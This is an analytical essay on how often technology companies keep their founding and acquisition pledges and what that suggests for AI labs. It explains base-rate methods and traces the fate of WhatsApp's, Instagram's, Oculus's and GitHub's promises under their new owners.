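# How often technology companies keep the pledges they make at acquisitions and foundings, and what this predicts for AI labs

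## What is a base rate for a company's pledge, and when is a pledge broken?

Technology companies often make public promises, especially when they are founded or acquired. A founder may promise that a service will never carry advertising. A buyer may promise that the acquired company will keep its own managers, or that its users' data will stay separate from the buyer's. Facebook's 2014 purchase of the messaging service WhatsApp is probably the best-known case. AI laboratories now make similar promises about safety, their missions and who controls them. Outsiders deciding how far to rely on these promises can start by looking at whether companies kept the earlier ones.

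A founding pledge is a public promise about what a company will or will not do, made by its founders at or near its start. An acquisition pledge is a public promise about how the new owner will run the acquired company, made by the buyer or the seller when the parties announce the sale or an authority approves it.

Either kind of pledge has to be specific enough to check. *The Fulfillment of Parties' Election Pledges* (Thomson, Royed and colleagues, 2016), a study of election manifestos, counted only commitments detailed enough for a researcher to test after the election. That standard would include "we will not show advertisements" but exclude "we care about our users." A promise to run a company "independently" is a borderline case, because a researcher can test it only after deciding what would contradict it, such as a shared login or the departure of the founders.

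### From past cases to a first estimate

A base rate is the share of comparable past cases in which some outcome occurred. Forecasters use it as the starting estimate for a new case. The past cases they judge comparable are the reference class.

Suppose a large firm buys a small note-taking app and promises to keep it free of advertising. A researcher finds twenty earlier sales in which the buyer of a consumer app made the same promise. In eight of them, the app carried advertising within five years, so the first estimate is a 40% chance that the note-taking app will too.

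That figure doesn't use any details about the note-taking app itself. Leaving them out is useful because people who reason only from the details of their own case tend to be too hopeful. Flyvbjerg (2006), in *From Nobel Prize to Project Management*, retells a story from the psychologist Daniel Kahneman, who was once on a team writing a school curriculum in Israel. The members guessed that they would need between 18 and 30 months. Then one of them asked the team's curriculum expert how similar teams had fared. The expert recalled that about 40% had given up and none of the others had finished in less than seven years, but hadn't used this knowledge in the first guess. The team carried on and took eight years.

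The base rate can then be adjusted for the details of the case. *Reference Class Forecasting for Hong Kong's Major Roadworks Projects* (2017) recommends adjusting only on strong evidence that the new case is better or worse than the old ones, because a loose adjustment can bring back the original optimism. A contract that lets users of the note-taking app sue over the first advertisement might count as strong evidence. A warm statement from the new owner would not, since the buyers in the other twenty sales presumably made warm statements too.

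The harder choice is which past cases to count. Suppose six of the twenty buyers already earned most of their money from advertising, and five of those six broke the promise, compared with three of the other fourteen. If the buyer of the note-taking app is also an advertising company, the estimate could be 40%, based on all twenty sales, or 83%, based on the six by advertising companies. Those six resemble the new case more, but with so few sales, one different outcome would change the figure by about 17 percentage points. Flyvbjerg advises choosing a class broad enough to be statistically meaningful and narrow enough to be truly comparable, but this doesn't settle which class to use. He adds that the choice is harder when precedents are scarce, as with new and unfamiliar technologies, a caution that is quite relevant to AI labs.

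### Promises by sellers and promises by buyers

A seller who makes a pledge at an acquisition is describing conduct that someone else will soon control, so even a sincere pledge is weak evidence of what the next owner will do. Palmer Luckey, who founded the headset maker Oculus and sold it to Facebook, wrote after Facebook dropped one such promise that he had "really believed" in it, as UploadVR reported. Elections offer a rough parallel, since Thomson and colleagues found that parties that entered government fulfilled far more of their pledges than parties that did not.

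Sellers could bind the buyer by writing the promise into the sale contract, but they seldom do. In *For Whom Corporate Leaders Bargain*, Bebchuk, Kastiel and Tallarita (2020) examined the terms of 105 private equity purchases of US public companies between 2000 and 2019. All the companies were incorporated in states whose laws expressly allow directors to consider the interests of employees and others when they sell. In 95% of the deals, the sellers negotiated no limit on the buyer's freedom to fire staff. Very few contracts contained a pledge by the buyer to keep the headquarters in place or to continue local investment or philanthropy, and those pledges were vague and gave the people who stood to benefit no right to enforce them. Bebchuk and colleagues attribute this to the sellers' incentives, since a protection that costs the buyer money may lower the price, and the sellers gain nothing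 from it once they have left.

The incentive is present in any sale, although private equity firms are not technology companies and a founder who cares about a product may bargain harder than a hired chief executive. *How Twitter Pushed Stakeholders under the Bus* (Bebchuk, Kastiel and Toniolo, 2023) argues that Twitter's leaders set aside the mission and values they had professed for years when they negotiated the company's sale to Elon Musk.

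A buyer's promise is different, because the buyer will have the power to keep it or drop it, and perhaps a motive to drop it. Economists call this the time consistency problem. The policy that is best to announce in advance, while it can still influence what other people do, is often no longer the best one to carry out after they have acted. The Nobel Prize's *Popular information* (2004) on the work of Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott gives the example of a government that pledges a tax cut for investors and withdraws it once they have invested. The government can do this without any change in its aims.

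The same reasoning applies to a company. On the day of the sale, a promise of no advertising may persuade the founders to sign and the users to stay. Five years later, the founders have left and the users have all their notes in the app, but the promise still costs the owner advertising revenue every year. Even an owner who made the promise sincerely can find it expensive to keep. Often a new chief executive who never made the promise decides whether to keep it. Founding pledges come under the same pressure more slowly, as investors come in and founders sell their shares or leave.

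### Four outcomes

On any date at which someone checks it, a pledge has one of four outcomes.

| Outcome | Meaning | Invented example from the note-taking app |
|---|---|---|
| Kept | Still honoured at the date of checking | The buyer promised no advertising, and the app carries none today |
| Broken | Contradicted or withdrawn while in force | The buyer promised no advertising and introduced it in the fourth year |
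| Expired | Honoured until a stated end date | The buyer promised to keep the app's office open for five years, did so, and closed it in the sixth |
| Unknown | No reliable record | The buyer promised to store users' notes separately, and no outsider can tell whether it does |

A company breaks a pledge whether it openly withdraws it or quietly acts against it. Announcing the withdrawal is more honest, but the people who relied on the pledge lose the same thing. A pledge that expires is not broken, because the company delivered all that it had offered.

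The "unknown" category can be large enough to decide the result. *Limited accountability and awareness of corporate emissions target outcomes* (Jiang, Kim and Lu, 2025) followed 1,041 firms with targets for cutting greenhouse gas emissions by 2020. It found that 633 met the target, 88 missed it and 320 never disclosed the outcome. The failure rate is therefore 8.5% of all the firms, 12% of those with a known outcome, or 39% if every silent firm failed. Some of the silent firms had replaced the old target with a more ambitious one. But among the silent firms whose results Jiang and colleagues could work out from emissions data, 63% would have missed the original target. Counting the silent firms as successes, or leaving them out, would therefore badly understate the failure rate.

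### The unit, the partial breach and the time horizon

A failure rate also depends on whether it counts promises or companies. If one company makes nine promises and keeps them all, and another makes a single promise and breaks it, the failure rate is one in ten for promises and one in two for companies. The first rate is useful for judging a particular promise, and the second for judging whether a company will keep all its promises.

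The gap can be just as wide in real data. Sixteen AI companies signed eight voluntary commitments to the White House in 2023 and 2024. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) divided the eight into 30 yes-or-no indicators and scored each company on the documents it had published. The average score was 53%, but no company satisfied every indicator. The highest score was OpenAI's, at 83%. Wang and colleagues also gave a zero wherever they found too little public evidence, although the companies had mostly not promised to publish any. The missing 47% therefore includes both commitments that were broken and commitments whose status is unknown.

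A company can also keep a promise in part. The buyer of the note-taking app, for example, might introduce advertising in only one country or on a single settings page. PolitiFact, a US fact-checking organisation, added a middle grade, "compromise", for such cases when it tracked Barack Obama's campaign promises. Holan (2013), in *Obama's first-term campaign promises*, reported 47% kept, 26% compromise and 23% broken, and combined the first two grades to say that Obama had fulfilled or made substantial progress on 73%. PolitiFact's *Obameter* has similar proportions, with 255 of 533 promises rated kept, 146 compromise and 125 broken. In both sources, Obama kept about half of his promises, or about three quarters if compromises count as kept.

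A strict rule seems right for a promise that contains the word "never", since a single advertisement breaks a promise never to show ads. A promise of independence can be kept to different degrees, and a strict rule would count almost every such promise as broken within months. It matters most that the researcher fixes the rule before looking at the outcomes and also applies it to companies they like.

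Whether a pledge counts as kept or broken can depend on the time horizon, which is easy to forget. Suppose that in 2010 a buyer promises that a photo-sharing app will never carry advertising, and the first advertisement appears in 2016. A researcher who checks in 2012 correctly records the promise as kept, and one who checks in 2020 correctly records it as broken. "Forty per cent of such promises fail" therefore means very little without a period such as "within five years". Recording the promise only as "broken" also leaves out the six years in which users got what the buyer had promised them, and a user who needed the app for only three of those years lost nothing.

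A promise to refrain from something, such as advertising or sharing data, stays kept until the company breaks it. If such promises have no end date, the share broken in a fixed group of them can only rise over time. They are easiest to keep in the first year, when the company only has to carry on as before, so an early count understates how often they are broken. An early count has the opposite effect on promises to do something, because a company needs time to carry them out. Apple signed the White House commitments in July 2024, and Wang and colleagues counted only what it had published by the end of that December. Apple had the lowest score, 13%, perhaps partly because it had only five months to act.

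### Famous failures and young promises

Most people who think about corporate promises think first of a scandal. A list of cases drawn from memory or newspapers is likely to suffer from selection bias, which arises when cases enter a sample because of how they turned out. Newspapers are unlikely to report, for example, that an app that promised not to carry advertising still has none after ten years.

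Müller (2020), in *Newspapers focus at least twice as much on broken than on fulfilled*, examined more than 430,000 statements about political promises in 22 newspapers from Australia, Canada, Ireland and the United Kingdom. On average, the papers wrote about broken promises 2 to 2.5 times as often as about fulfilled ones, and all 22 gave broken promises more coverage. Thomson and colleagues found that most governing parties fulfil a high share of their pledges, so a reader who estimated the failure rate from the news would put it far too high.

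Famous cases do not always overrepresent broken pledges, so the share broken among them cannot always serve as an upper limit. Jiang and colleagues found press coverage of 48 of the 633 firms that met their emissions targets and of only 3 of the 88 that missed them, and all three had admitted the failure themselves. The direction of the bias probably depends on who is watching. Opposition parties and political reporters look for broken election promises, but hardly anyone was checking emissions targets that firms had set years before. Company pledges vary in how easily outsiders can check them. Every user of an app can see an advertisement, but an outsider is unlikely to notice that two databases have been merged.

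Researchers can avoid selection bias by starting from a list compiled without regard to outcomes, such as every company that made a certain promise in a certain year, and following every company on it. Even with a complete list, if half the promises are a year old, most of those will count as kept simply because they have had so little time to fail. Statisticians call this problem censoring, which means that observation stops before the event has happened, so nobody knows when or whether it will. It is common in medical research, since some patients are still well when a trial ends and others stop attending. Clark, Bradburn and colleagues (2003) caution in *Survival Analysis Part I* that the plain share of patients who have relapsed can mislead because it ignores how long each of them stayed well first.

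The usual remedy is to count each case only for as long as someone was observing it. A one-year-old promise then counts as evidence about the first year but not the fifth. Clark and colleagues explain that this works only if the cases that are no longer observed are no more likely to fail than the ones that still are. That is a reasonable assumption when a promise is merely young, but much less safe when a company has stopped talking about its promise. The firms that went silent about their emissions targets had more often been behind schedule in earlier years than the firms that went on to meet theirs.

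## What did WhatsApp and Facebook promise, and how long did each promise last?

WhatsApp began in 2009 as a cheap alternative to text messages. Its founders, Jan Koum and Brian Acton, grew to dislike advertising while working at Yahoo, so they charged many users about a dollar a year instead. On February 19, 2014, Facebook, which renamed itself Meta in 2021, announced that it would buy the company for $16 billion, plus $3 billion in stock for the founders and employees.

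WhatsApp and Facebook made at least three promises at the time of the sale, covering advertising, user data and independence, and WhatsApp added a fourth, on encryption, two years later. People often remember these as a single broken promise, but different people made them in different words. One lasted about 30 months, another more than eleven years, and the encryption promise still stands.

### The wording, from 2012 to the sale

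Koum argued against advertising in a blog post, "Why we don't sell ads", which Threema's *Online Ads and Data Privacy* (2025) dates to June 18, 2012. In passages that Gruber (2025) reprinted, Koum wrote that ads interrupt people's thoughts and that the companies selling them put much of their engineering into collecting personal data. "Your data isn't even in the picture," he wrote of WhatsApp. In another passage, which appears in Mother Jones' *WhatsApp, Bought by Facebook for $19 Billion, Promotes a Radical Anti-Corporate Message* (2014), he wrote that the founders had not wanted to build "just another ad clearinghouse".

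Koum's 2012 post explained why WhatsApp carried no ads but did not say that it never would, so it is a weaker founding pledge than its reputation suggests. Acton was blunter in a note that Koum kept taped to his desk: "No Ads! No Games! No Gimmicks!" But the note was a reminder between colleagues, and the public learned of it only when the company was sold.

The promises became more definite on the day of the sale. In a post that NDTV reproduced, Koum told users that "nothing" would change for them. He said WhatsApp would "remain autonomous and operate independently" and keep charging a nominal fee, and users could "still count on absolutely no ads interrupting your communication". Unusually for a seller, Koum stayed on as chief executive and was about to join Facebook's board, so he had some power to keep these promises while he remained.

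Facebook promised less than WhatsApp did. Facebook (2014) wrote in its press release that WhatsApp would "continue to operate independently and retain its brand", keep its headquarters in Mountain View and stay separate from Facebook's Messenger app. The company did not mention advertising or user data. The evidence that it promised anything about advertising comes from *WhatsApp Milestone*, published the same day by Sequoia Capital, a venture capital firm that had invested in WhatsApp. Sequoia wrote that Facebook had "assured Jan and Brian that WhatsApp will remain ad free". The statement is clear but second-hand, and Sequoia was about to make a great deal of money from the sale.

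Many users worried more about their data. On March 17, 2014, Koum responded in WhatsApp's *Setting the record straight* by listing things the company did not know about its users, including their birthdays, home addresses, workplaces and locations. He wrote that it had "no plans to change that" and called speculation to the contrary irresponsible. Companies often say "no plans" to leave themselves room to change course. The list left out phone numbers, which WhatsApp held because people signed up with them.

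WhatsApp had made a firmer commitment in its privacy policy. As Mondaq summarised it, the company would not use people's information for advertising, or sell it to others for marketing, unless they consented, an exception that became important later.

These statements gained some legal weight on April 10, 2014, when Jessica Rich, head of the consumer protection bureau at the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), wrote to both companies. In a passage quoted by Hunton, Rich said that WhatsApp's promises went further than "the protections currently promised to Facebook users" and that WhatsApp had to keep honouring them whoever owned it. According to the FTC, Rich also pointed out that both companies had told consumers that WhatsApp would continue its current privacy practices after a sale, which would make the promise about data Facebook's as well as WhatsApp's.

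Rich warned that breaking the promise could violate the federal ban on deceptive practices, and perhaps also a 2011 order settling earlier FTC charges against Facebook. She said the companies needed users' affirmative consent before materially changing how they used data WhatsApp had already collected. For data it collected later, she only recommended letting people opt out.

### Data sharing after 30 months

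WhatsApp dropped its subscription fee in January 2016, when it had nearly a billion users. Collecting a dollar from each was difficult because many had no bank card, Fortune (2016) reported. The change technically ended the promise of a nominal fee 23 months after it was made on the day of the sale. In 2012, when people asked why WhatsApp charged money, Koum had answered, "Have you considered the alternative?" Few people complain when a service becomes free, but the fee had been the founders' alternative to advertising.

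On August 25, 2016, WhatsApp changed its privacy policy to let Facebook use WhatsApp users' phone numbers and other account information to suggest friends and target ads on Facebook. Existing users could opt out. The change came 30 months after the companies announced the sale, 29 months after Koum's reassurance about data, and less than 23 months after the sale closed in October 2014. Griffin's article in the Independent, *WhatsApp data sharing with Facebook* (2016), used the 2012 post to explain why people were so angry.

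This change broke the data promise. Rich had recommended an opt-out for new data, but she had demanded affirmative consent for old data, which included existing users' phone numbers. Users did tap "agree" on the new terms, which WhatsApp could cite as consent. But the option to share was already switched on when they did, and tapping "agree" to reach one's messages is weak consent. The FTC never sued either company over the change, so no US court has ruled on the question.

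In May 2017 the European Commission fined Facebook €110 million for giving it incorrect or misleading information during its 2014 review of the sale. Facebook had said there was no reliable way to match Facebook and WhatsApp accounts automatically, but the 2016 policy relied on such matching. The Commission found that matching was already technically possible in 2014 and that Facebook staff knew this. Acton told Forbes in 2018 that he had been coached to tell European officials that combining the two companies' data would be very difficult.

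The Commission fined Facebook for a false statement about what it could do in 2014, not for the sharing itself. The fine was well under 1% of the purchase price, and the Commission did not revoke its approval of the sale. The finding also matters for estimating how long promises last, because it shows that some people inside Facebook already knew the most important technical obstacle to sharing did not exist when the companies were reassuring users and regulators in 2014.

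Many users seem to have first noticed the sharing in January 2021, when WhatsApp told them to accept a revised policy or lose the use of the app. Large numbers downloaded rival apps. WhatsApp said the revision mainly concerned messages to businesses and did not widen the sharing with Facebook. It moved the deadline from February to May and eventually backed away from cutting people off. That September, Ireland's data protection regulator fined WhatsApp €225 million for failing to tell people clearly how it used their data and shared it with other Facebook companies. WhatsApp challenged the decision. By then, the original promise had been broken for five years. Dating its failure by the public outcry would make it seem to have lasted almost seven years instead of two and a half.

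### Independence and the founders' departures

It is harder to say how long the promise of independence lasted, because an owner can reduce independence gradually and in private. The earliest sign of trouble is an email from the trial of the FTC's antitrust case against Meta, reported by Feiner (2025) in *Did WhatsApp really need Meta?* In November 2014, nine months after the acquisition was announced, a WhatsApp employee told the founders that Facebook executives had "some reservation" about promoting WhatsApp in countries where Messenger was already ahead. A reservation is not an order, but this one suggests that Facebook's other products were already affecting WhatsApp's choices.

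The 2016 data change is stronger evidence. According to Feiner, Facebook "successfully pressured" WhatsApp into rewriting its terms. Facebook also pushed for a business version of the app. Acton testified that he was "adamantly against" this because it might weaken the app's encryption, and the product launched after he left.

Acton left in 2017 after clashing with Facebook executives over advertising. Part of the founders' payment was stock that vested gradually over the four years after the sale closed, and he gave up about $800 million of it by leaving early. An FTC lawyer said at the trial that the stock Acton gave up would have been worth $4 billion by 2025. Koum announced his departure on April 30, 2018 (Fortune, 2018).

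Few sellers show at such cost that they meant what they said, but this did not protect WhatsApp's users. Acton told Forbes that the founders' contracts entitled them to all their remaining stock at once if Facebook began making money from WhatsApp without their agreement, for example through advertising. When Acton tried to use the clause, Facebook's lawyers answered that the company was only exploring such plans, and he chose not to fight. The clause could have made it expensive for Facebook to break its promise, but the money would have gone to the founders, and users had no claim under it.

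The founders also gave up some independence by choice. Acton testified that they moved WhatsApp onto Facebook's data centres even though it could run well without them. They wanted Facebook to keep the app going after they left, and the move helped by making WhatsApp harder to separate from Facebook.

Several narrower promises in Facebook's press release lasted better. WhatsApp still has its own name and is separate from Messenger, and it describes itself as "a separate app". The promise about the headquarters did not last, because WhatsApp later moved from Mountain View to Facebook's campus in Menlo Park. Meta now also chooses who runs WhatsApp. In June 2026 it announced a $900 million investment in the Indian payments company CRED and put CRED's founder, Kunal Shah, in charge of WhatsApp. Analysts saw the appointment as an attempt to raise WhatsApp's revenue, according to TechNews' *「印度經驗」真能幫助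 WhatsApp 成功變現？* (2026).

At least three dates for the end of WhatsApp's independence are therefore defensible. After nine months the founders heard of the first interference, after 30 months Facebook prevailed on a major policy, and after 50 months the second founder announced he was leaving. The 30-month date seems best, because it is the first known time Facebook got its way on something WhatsApp had publicly promised not to change.

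### Advertising after eleven years

The advertising promise nearly failed much earlier. Facebook announced plans in 2018 to put ads in Status, where WhatsApp users post photos and videos that disappear after a day, but later shelved them, according to NextPit. By early 2020 WhatsApp had disbanded the team working on ads and deleted its work from the app's code, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited by NDTV. Facebook made no official statement, so users could not tell whether it had abandoned the ads or only postponed them.

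WhatsApp had only postponed ads. On June 16, 2025, it announced ads in Status and paid promotion for channels, which are public feeds that users can follow. Fortune (2025) noted that these features ran counter to the founders' vision. The announcement came 11 years and 4 months after the sale-day promise, and two days short of 13 years after Koum's post against advertising.

WhatsApp still had no ads after its founders left, and it carried none for another seven years after Koum announced his departure. It isn't clear why Facebook waited so long. It was earning huge sums from its other apps and could afford to wait, and it may have feared that people would switch to a rival.

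The ads use some data that WhatsApp did not hold in 2014. WhatsApp tells advertisers that it uses information such as a person's country code and, in some cases, age. Sequoia Capital had listed age among the details that WhatsApp did not collect. Two privacy groups also object to the use of data from Meta's other services. noyb's *WhatsApp is getting ads using personal data from Instagram and Facebook* presents this use as fact, while Privacy International's *What the app?* warns that the ads will "potentially draw from data" held by those services.

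### Encryption, a later promise

End-to-end encryption scrambles a message so that only the sender's and recipient's devices can read it, not the company carrying it. None of the main statements of February and March 2014 promised this. Sequoia Capital praised WhatsApp at the time for deleting messages from its servers after delivering them. WhatsApp finished introducing end-to-end encryption for its users in April 2016, when Facebook owned it and both founders were still there.

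More than ten years later, WhatsApp still tells users that nobody outside a chat, "not even WhatsApp", can see or hear what is in it. On the public record, it has kept this promise. Unlike the others, this promise is built into the software, so withdrawing it would take a deliberate technical change that outside researchers might detect. Meta would also find it awkward to abandon the promise now that it relies on it to defend the ads.

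The encryption also shows that a buyer can do more than it promised. Counting only the 2014 pledges would leave out this privacy protection, which WhatsApp's users gained under Facebook.

### What the parties expected in 2014

In 2020 the FTC sued Facebook for maintaining an illegal monopoly by buying Instagram and WhatsApp. At the trial in spring 2025, Acton conceded that WhatsApp's founders had sold without securing a firm commitment against advertising, and testified that he understood Facebook's price probably depended in part on plans to advertise. NDTV's *WhatsApp Had No Plans To Compete With Facebook* gives a slightly weaker version, in which Acton did not know how Facebook had arrived at its offer but assumed that advertising was a component.

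This does not quite contradict Sequoia Capital's report that Facebook had "assured" the founders, since Facebook could have given a real assurance in conversation without making a firm commitment. But it does make the sale-day promise look less reliable. Koum told the public that users could count on "absolutely no ads" while his co-founder assumed that Facebook had paid partly for the chance to show ads.

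An FTC expert testified that WhatsApp was losing about $138 million a year in 2013 and argued that these losses mattered more than Acton's stated refusal to accept ads (May, 2025, *WhatsApp’s founders must 'face reality,' US FTC expert says in Meta trial*). Acton replied that subscriptions could have worked. He testified that they had succeeded in seven countries by 2014 and that WhatsApp could have raised its price.

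Facebook paid $19 billion for WhatsApp. The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Memorandum Opinion* (2024), a pretrial ruling, summarises FTC evidence that most earlier valuations were $12.5 billion or less. Using a later valuation by the accounting firm KPMG, the FTC put the premium at $10.9 billion. The high price may suggest that Facebook expected to sell advertising on WhatsApp. But Facebook might also have paid it to keep a potential rival out of Google's hands, and the FTC's own case was based on Facebook's fear that WhatsApp would grow into a social network.

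Meta and the FTC both had reasons to present the founders' promise as they did in court. Meta wanted to show that WhatsApp would never have become a competitor, so its lawyers argued that the founders sincerely rejected advertising and stressed their "deep aversion" to it. The FTC wanted to show that WhatsApp would have had to find new revenue and might have expanded to get it, so it questioned whether the founders could have kept refusing ads. Meta announced ads in WhatsApp only weeks after making its argument.

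The judge never had to decide who was right, because Meta won in November 2025 on the ground that the FTC had failed to prove Meta holds a monopoly today. Both sides agreed that WhatsApp lay outside the market in dispute, so the judge wrote that it "will now disappear from the case" in the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Memorandum Opinion* (2025). The FTC appealed, and more than two dozen state attorneys general backed it in June 2026, according to Law360's *Federal Trade Commission v. Meta Platforms, Inc*. In October the FTC was still asking the appeals court to revive the case, MediaPost's *FTC Presses To Revive Antitrust Case Against Meta* (2026) reports. Even if the FTC wins, the courts will be ruling on competition, not on whether Facebook kept its word.

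### The verdict at two, five and twelve years

The table counts the three sale promises from February 19, 2014, and encryption from April 2016.

| Promise | First contrary act | Time elapsed | At 2 years | At 5 years | At 12 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No advertising | Ads in Status, June 2025 | 11 years 4 months | Kept | Kept | Broken |
| Unchanged privacy practices | Sharing with Facebook, August 2016 | 30 months | Kept | Broken | Broken |
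| Independent operation | Facebook prevails on the same change, August 2016 | 30 months | Kept | Broken | Broken |
| End-to-end encryption | None known | Over 10 years so far | Kept | Kept | Not yet reached |

A researcher who checked the three sale promises in February 2016 would have found none of them broken, and might have called WhatsApp a model acquisition. By 2019 two were broken, and by 2026 all three were. With a stricter rule and access to the email of November 2014, which was not public at the time, the researcher might have marked the independence promise as broken within the first year.

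The same decision broke both the data promise and the independence promise, so they count as only one piece of evidence about how long such promises last. The advertising promise, the most famous of the three, lasted by far the longest. WhatsApp showed no ads in the ten years after the sale.

### Meta's defence and the original wording

By a strict standard, the ads in WhatsApp's Updates tab break Koum's sale-day promise of no ads "interrupting your communication". Meta's case for the ads starts with their placement away from private chats, which a very narrow reading of Koum's words would allow. But people use Status to share their lives with friends, and an ad between two friends' posts interrupts that. In 2014 WhatsApp did little except carry messages, so users had no reason to think that the promise covered only part of it. Sequoia Capital's phrase, "ad free", rules out ads anywhere in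 the app. A researcher who allows partial credit could fairly give Meta some for keeping ads out of chats.

WhatsApp also points out that it does not use personal messages, calls, statuses or contacts to choose ads, and that encryption keeps the company from seeing what people write or say to each other. These limits do protect users, but Koum's objection to advertising in 2012 was largely about companies building profiles of people, and the aim he stated in 2014 was "knowing as little about you as possible". A company can learn a lot about someone without reading their messages, particularly if they also have a Facebook or Instagram account.

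The defence that WhatsApp notified its users has a better basis in the original wording, because the 2014 privacy policy allowed the company to use data for advertising with consent. If tapping "agree" in 2016 counts as consent, WhatsApp used an exception it had always stated. The FTC's demand for affirmative consent makes that argument hard to accept in the case of people whose numbers WhatsApp already held. People who joined after August 2016 accepted the new terms from the start, so the promise about data had never applied to them.

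## How have other promises of independence at technology acquisitions fared?

WhatsApp's sale is only one case, and people remember it largely because of how it turned out. It is fairer to choose cases by what the companies promised. The cases below are technology acquisitions of about $1 billion or more, announced between 2006 and 2020. In each, the buyer or seller publicly promised to keep the acquired company independent or its data separate, and no authority made that promise binding.

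The last condition excludes the chip designer Arm and the fitness-tracker maker Fitbit, and the price condition excludes the AI lab DeepMind. The companies that qualify include WhatsApp, Instagram, Oculus, Nest, Tumblr, LinkedIn, GitHub, Red Hat, YouTube, the advertising network DoubleClick and the games studio Supercell.

These are not all the sales that meet the rule. Nobody keeps a register of such promises, so a search mostly finds the ones that reporters or campaigners wrote about later. DoubleClick, for instance, comes from a list of broken promises that EFF, a digital rights group, published as a warning to competition regulators. Supercell came from a search for promises that lasted. The rule stops a researcher from leaving out inconvenient cases, but not from missing ones that nobody wrote about.

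A promise counts as broken from the owner's first clear act against its wording. Neither users' disappointment nor a founder's resignation is enough by itself, though a resignation often helps to date a change that happened in private.

### Instagram

Facebook announced on April 9, 2012 that it would buy the photo-sharing app Instagram for about $1 billion. In a post that Facebook (2012) included in its press release, Mark Zuckerberg wrote that the company was "committed to building and growing Instagram independently". He said Facebook should build on the app's strengths "rather than just trying to integrate everything into Facebook".

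As examples of this independence, Zuckerberg said people would still be able to follow others on Instagram separately from their Facebook friends and keep their photos off Facebook. Both remain possible, so the most concrete parts of the promise have lasted more than 14 years. The broader promise to grow Instagram independently is harder to judge because it depends on who made the decisions.

Facebook may never have intended Instagram to grow much. *Federal Trade Commission's Post-Trial Findings of Fact* (2025), a filing from the FTC's antitrust case against Meta, cites an internal document describing a plan to keep Instagram running but focus "all future development" on Facebook's "core products". The FTC was arguing that Facebook bought Instagram to remove a rival, so it had a reason to pick out this document. But Facebook did go on to invest in the app, which had 13 employees and no revenue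 when it was sold.

Kevin Systrom, one of Instagram's two founders, ran it for six years under Facebook. He testified in April 2025 that he often asked for staff and didn't get them. Nolan (2025) reports in *Instagram cofounder Kevin Systrom skewers Mark Zuckerberg* that Instagram was short of staff for video and data privacy. After the Cambridge Analytica scandal over the misuse of Facebook users' data, Facebook expanded its privacy work elsewhere but gave Instagram no additional privacy staff. In one email, Systrom told Facebook's chief technology officer that parts of Instagram were "starving".

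An independent company that runs short of staff can raise money or spend its own revenue to hire more, but Instagram had to persuade Facebook to let it hire. By this test, Instagram lost an important part of its independence as soon as the sale closed, and Zuckerberg's promise could only have meant that Facebook would use its control sparingly.

Facebook interfered more with Instagram in 2018. Systrom testified that Zuckerberg began cutting the notifications and links that sent Facebook's users to Instagram, because "he believed we were hurting Facebook's growth". *Instagram, Oculus, WhatsApp and More* (Field, 2018) describes reports that Zuckerberg had also become more involved in Instagram's daily operations. Facebook had reportedly resisted Instagram's plan for a video service, IGTV, fearing it would compete with Facebook's own. Systrom and his co-founder, Mike Krieger, resigned that September.

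The loss of free promotion is an odd kind of breach, since an independent Instagram would never have had links from Facebook. The motive matters more, because an owner that holds back one product to protect another is no longer letting the first grow independently. A reasonable date for the end of the promise is the founders' resignation, 6 years and 5 months after Facebook made it, although Systrom's account of the staffing disputes would support an earlier date.

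Meta answered that Instagram owed its growth to Facebook's money and technology. Systrom conceded that Instagram's growth as an independent company "could have gone either way", though he thought failure unlikely. Meta's answer may well be right, and it defends the sale, but it doesn't show that Facebook kept its promise. Meta also had a reason to stress how closely it had worked with Instagram, because the benefits of that work were part of its case in the antitrust trial.

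### Oculus

In March 2014, a month after announcing the WhatsApp purchase, Facebook agreed to pay $2 billion for Oculus, which was developing a virtual reality headset called the Rift. Zuckerberg wrote that Oculus would continue "operating independently within Facebook". The sale angered many people who had backed the headset on the crowdfunding site Kickstarter. To reassure them, Palmer Luckey, the founder who had built the first prototype, guaranteed on Reddit that they would not need to log in to Facebook every time they wanted to use the Rift.

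Luckey's guarantee is much easier to check than Zuckerberg's promise. Anyone with a headset could see whether it required a Facebook account, but outsiders could only guess how Facebook and Oculus divided decisions.

Brendan Iribe, who led Oculus as chief executive after the sale, stepped down in December 2016 to run one part of it. Luckey left in 2017, and Iribe left Facebook in October 2018. Field cites a TechCrunch report that Iribe and Facebook's executives had "fundamentally different views on the future of Oculus that grew deeper over time". If independence means that Oculus chose its own leaders and direction, a researcher could count the promise as broken less than three years after the sale. But companies also change chief executives for ordinary reasons, and Iribe initially stayed at Oculus after stepping down.

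On August 18, 2020, Facebook announced that, starting that October, everyone using an Oculus headset for the first time would need a Facebook account. People who already had a separate Oculus account could keep using it until the start of 2023. Facebook said a single account would make it easier to find and play with friends in virtual reality.

That was the first clear departure, 6 years and 5 months after the sale. A lawyer might argue that Luckey's guarantee still held, because it said "every time" and the new headsets did not ask for a password at each use. Luckey did not make that argument. He wrote in 2020 that Facebook had approved his promises when he made them and had continued to approve them afterwards. If so, the buyer made the promise as well as the seller, and its failure is better evidence of how buyers behave.

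In October 2021, Zuckerberg said people would no longer need a personal Facebook account to use the headsets, and mentioned the complaints Facebook had received. Germany's competition authority was also investigating the requirement. Meta introduced a separate kind of account in August 2022, so the requirement lasted about two years. By then the company was also retiring the Oculus name.

The promise still counts as broken despite the reversal, because Facebook contradicted it while it was in force. But the reversal matters to anyone buying a headset today, who gets most of what Luckey guaranteed. A table that records only the first breach doesn't show when companies later restore their promises.

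### GitHub

GitHub is a service where programmers store code and work on it together. Many of them distrusted Microsoft, which had spent years fighting open-source software, whose code anyone may read and reuse. On June 4, 2018, Microsoft announced that it would buy GitHub for $7.5 billion in stock and promised that GitHub would "operate independently to provide an open platform for all developers in all industries" (Microsoft, 2018).

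Microsoft made two promises, one of independence and one of openness, and was more specific about openness. Developers would still be able to use the programming languages, tools and operating systems they preferred, and run their code on any company's cloud. Microsoft did not define "independently", and from the first day it treated independence as compatible with choosing who ran GitHub. The same press release announced that Nat Friedman, a Microsoft vice president, would become GitHub's chief executive, and that GitHub's own chief executive would move to a technical post at Microsoft.

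The promise partly held for several years. Runtime's *Why Microsoft's decision to bury GitHub in its CoreAI group* reports that after a 2023 interview with GitHub's chief operating officer, Kyle Daigle, the publication concluded that GitHub could still decide how to use new technology, including Microsoft's AI. That freedom shrank as AI became central to Microsoft's business. GitHub's coding assistant, Copilot, had become one of Microsoft's most successful AI products, and Microsoft tied it more closely to its own code editor as rivals such as Cursor gained users.

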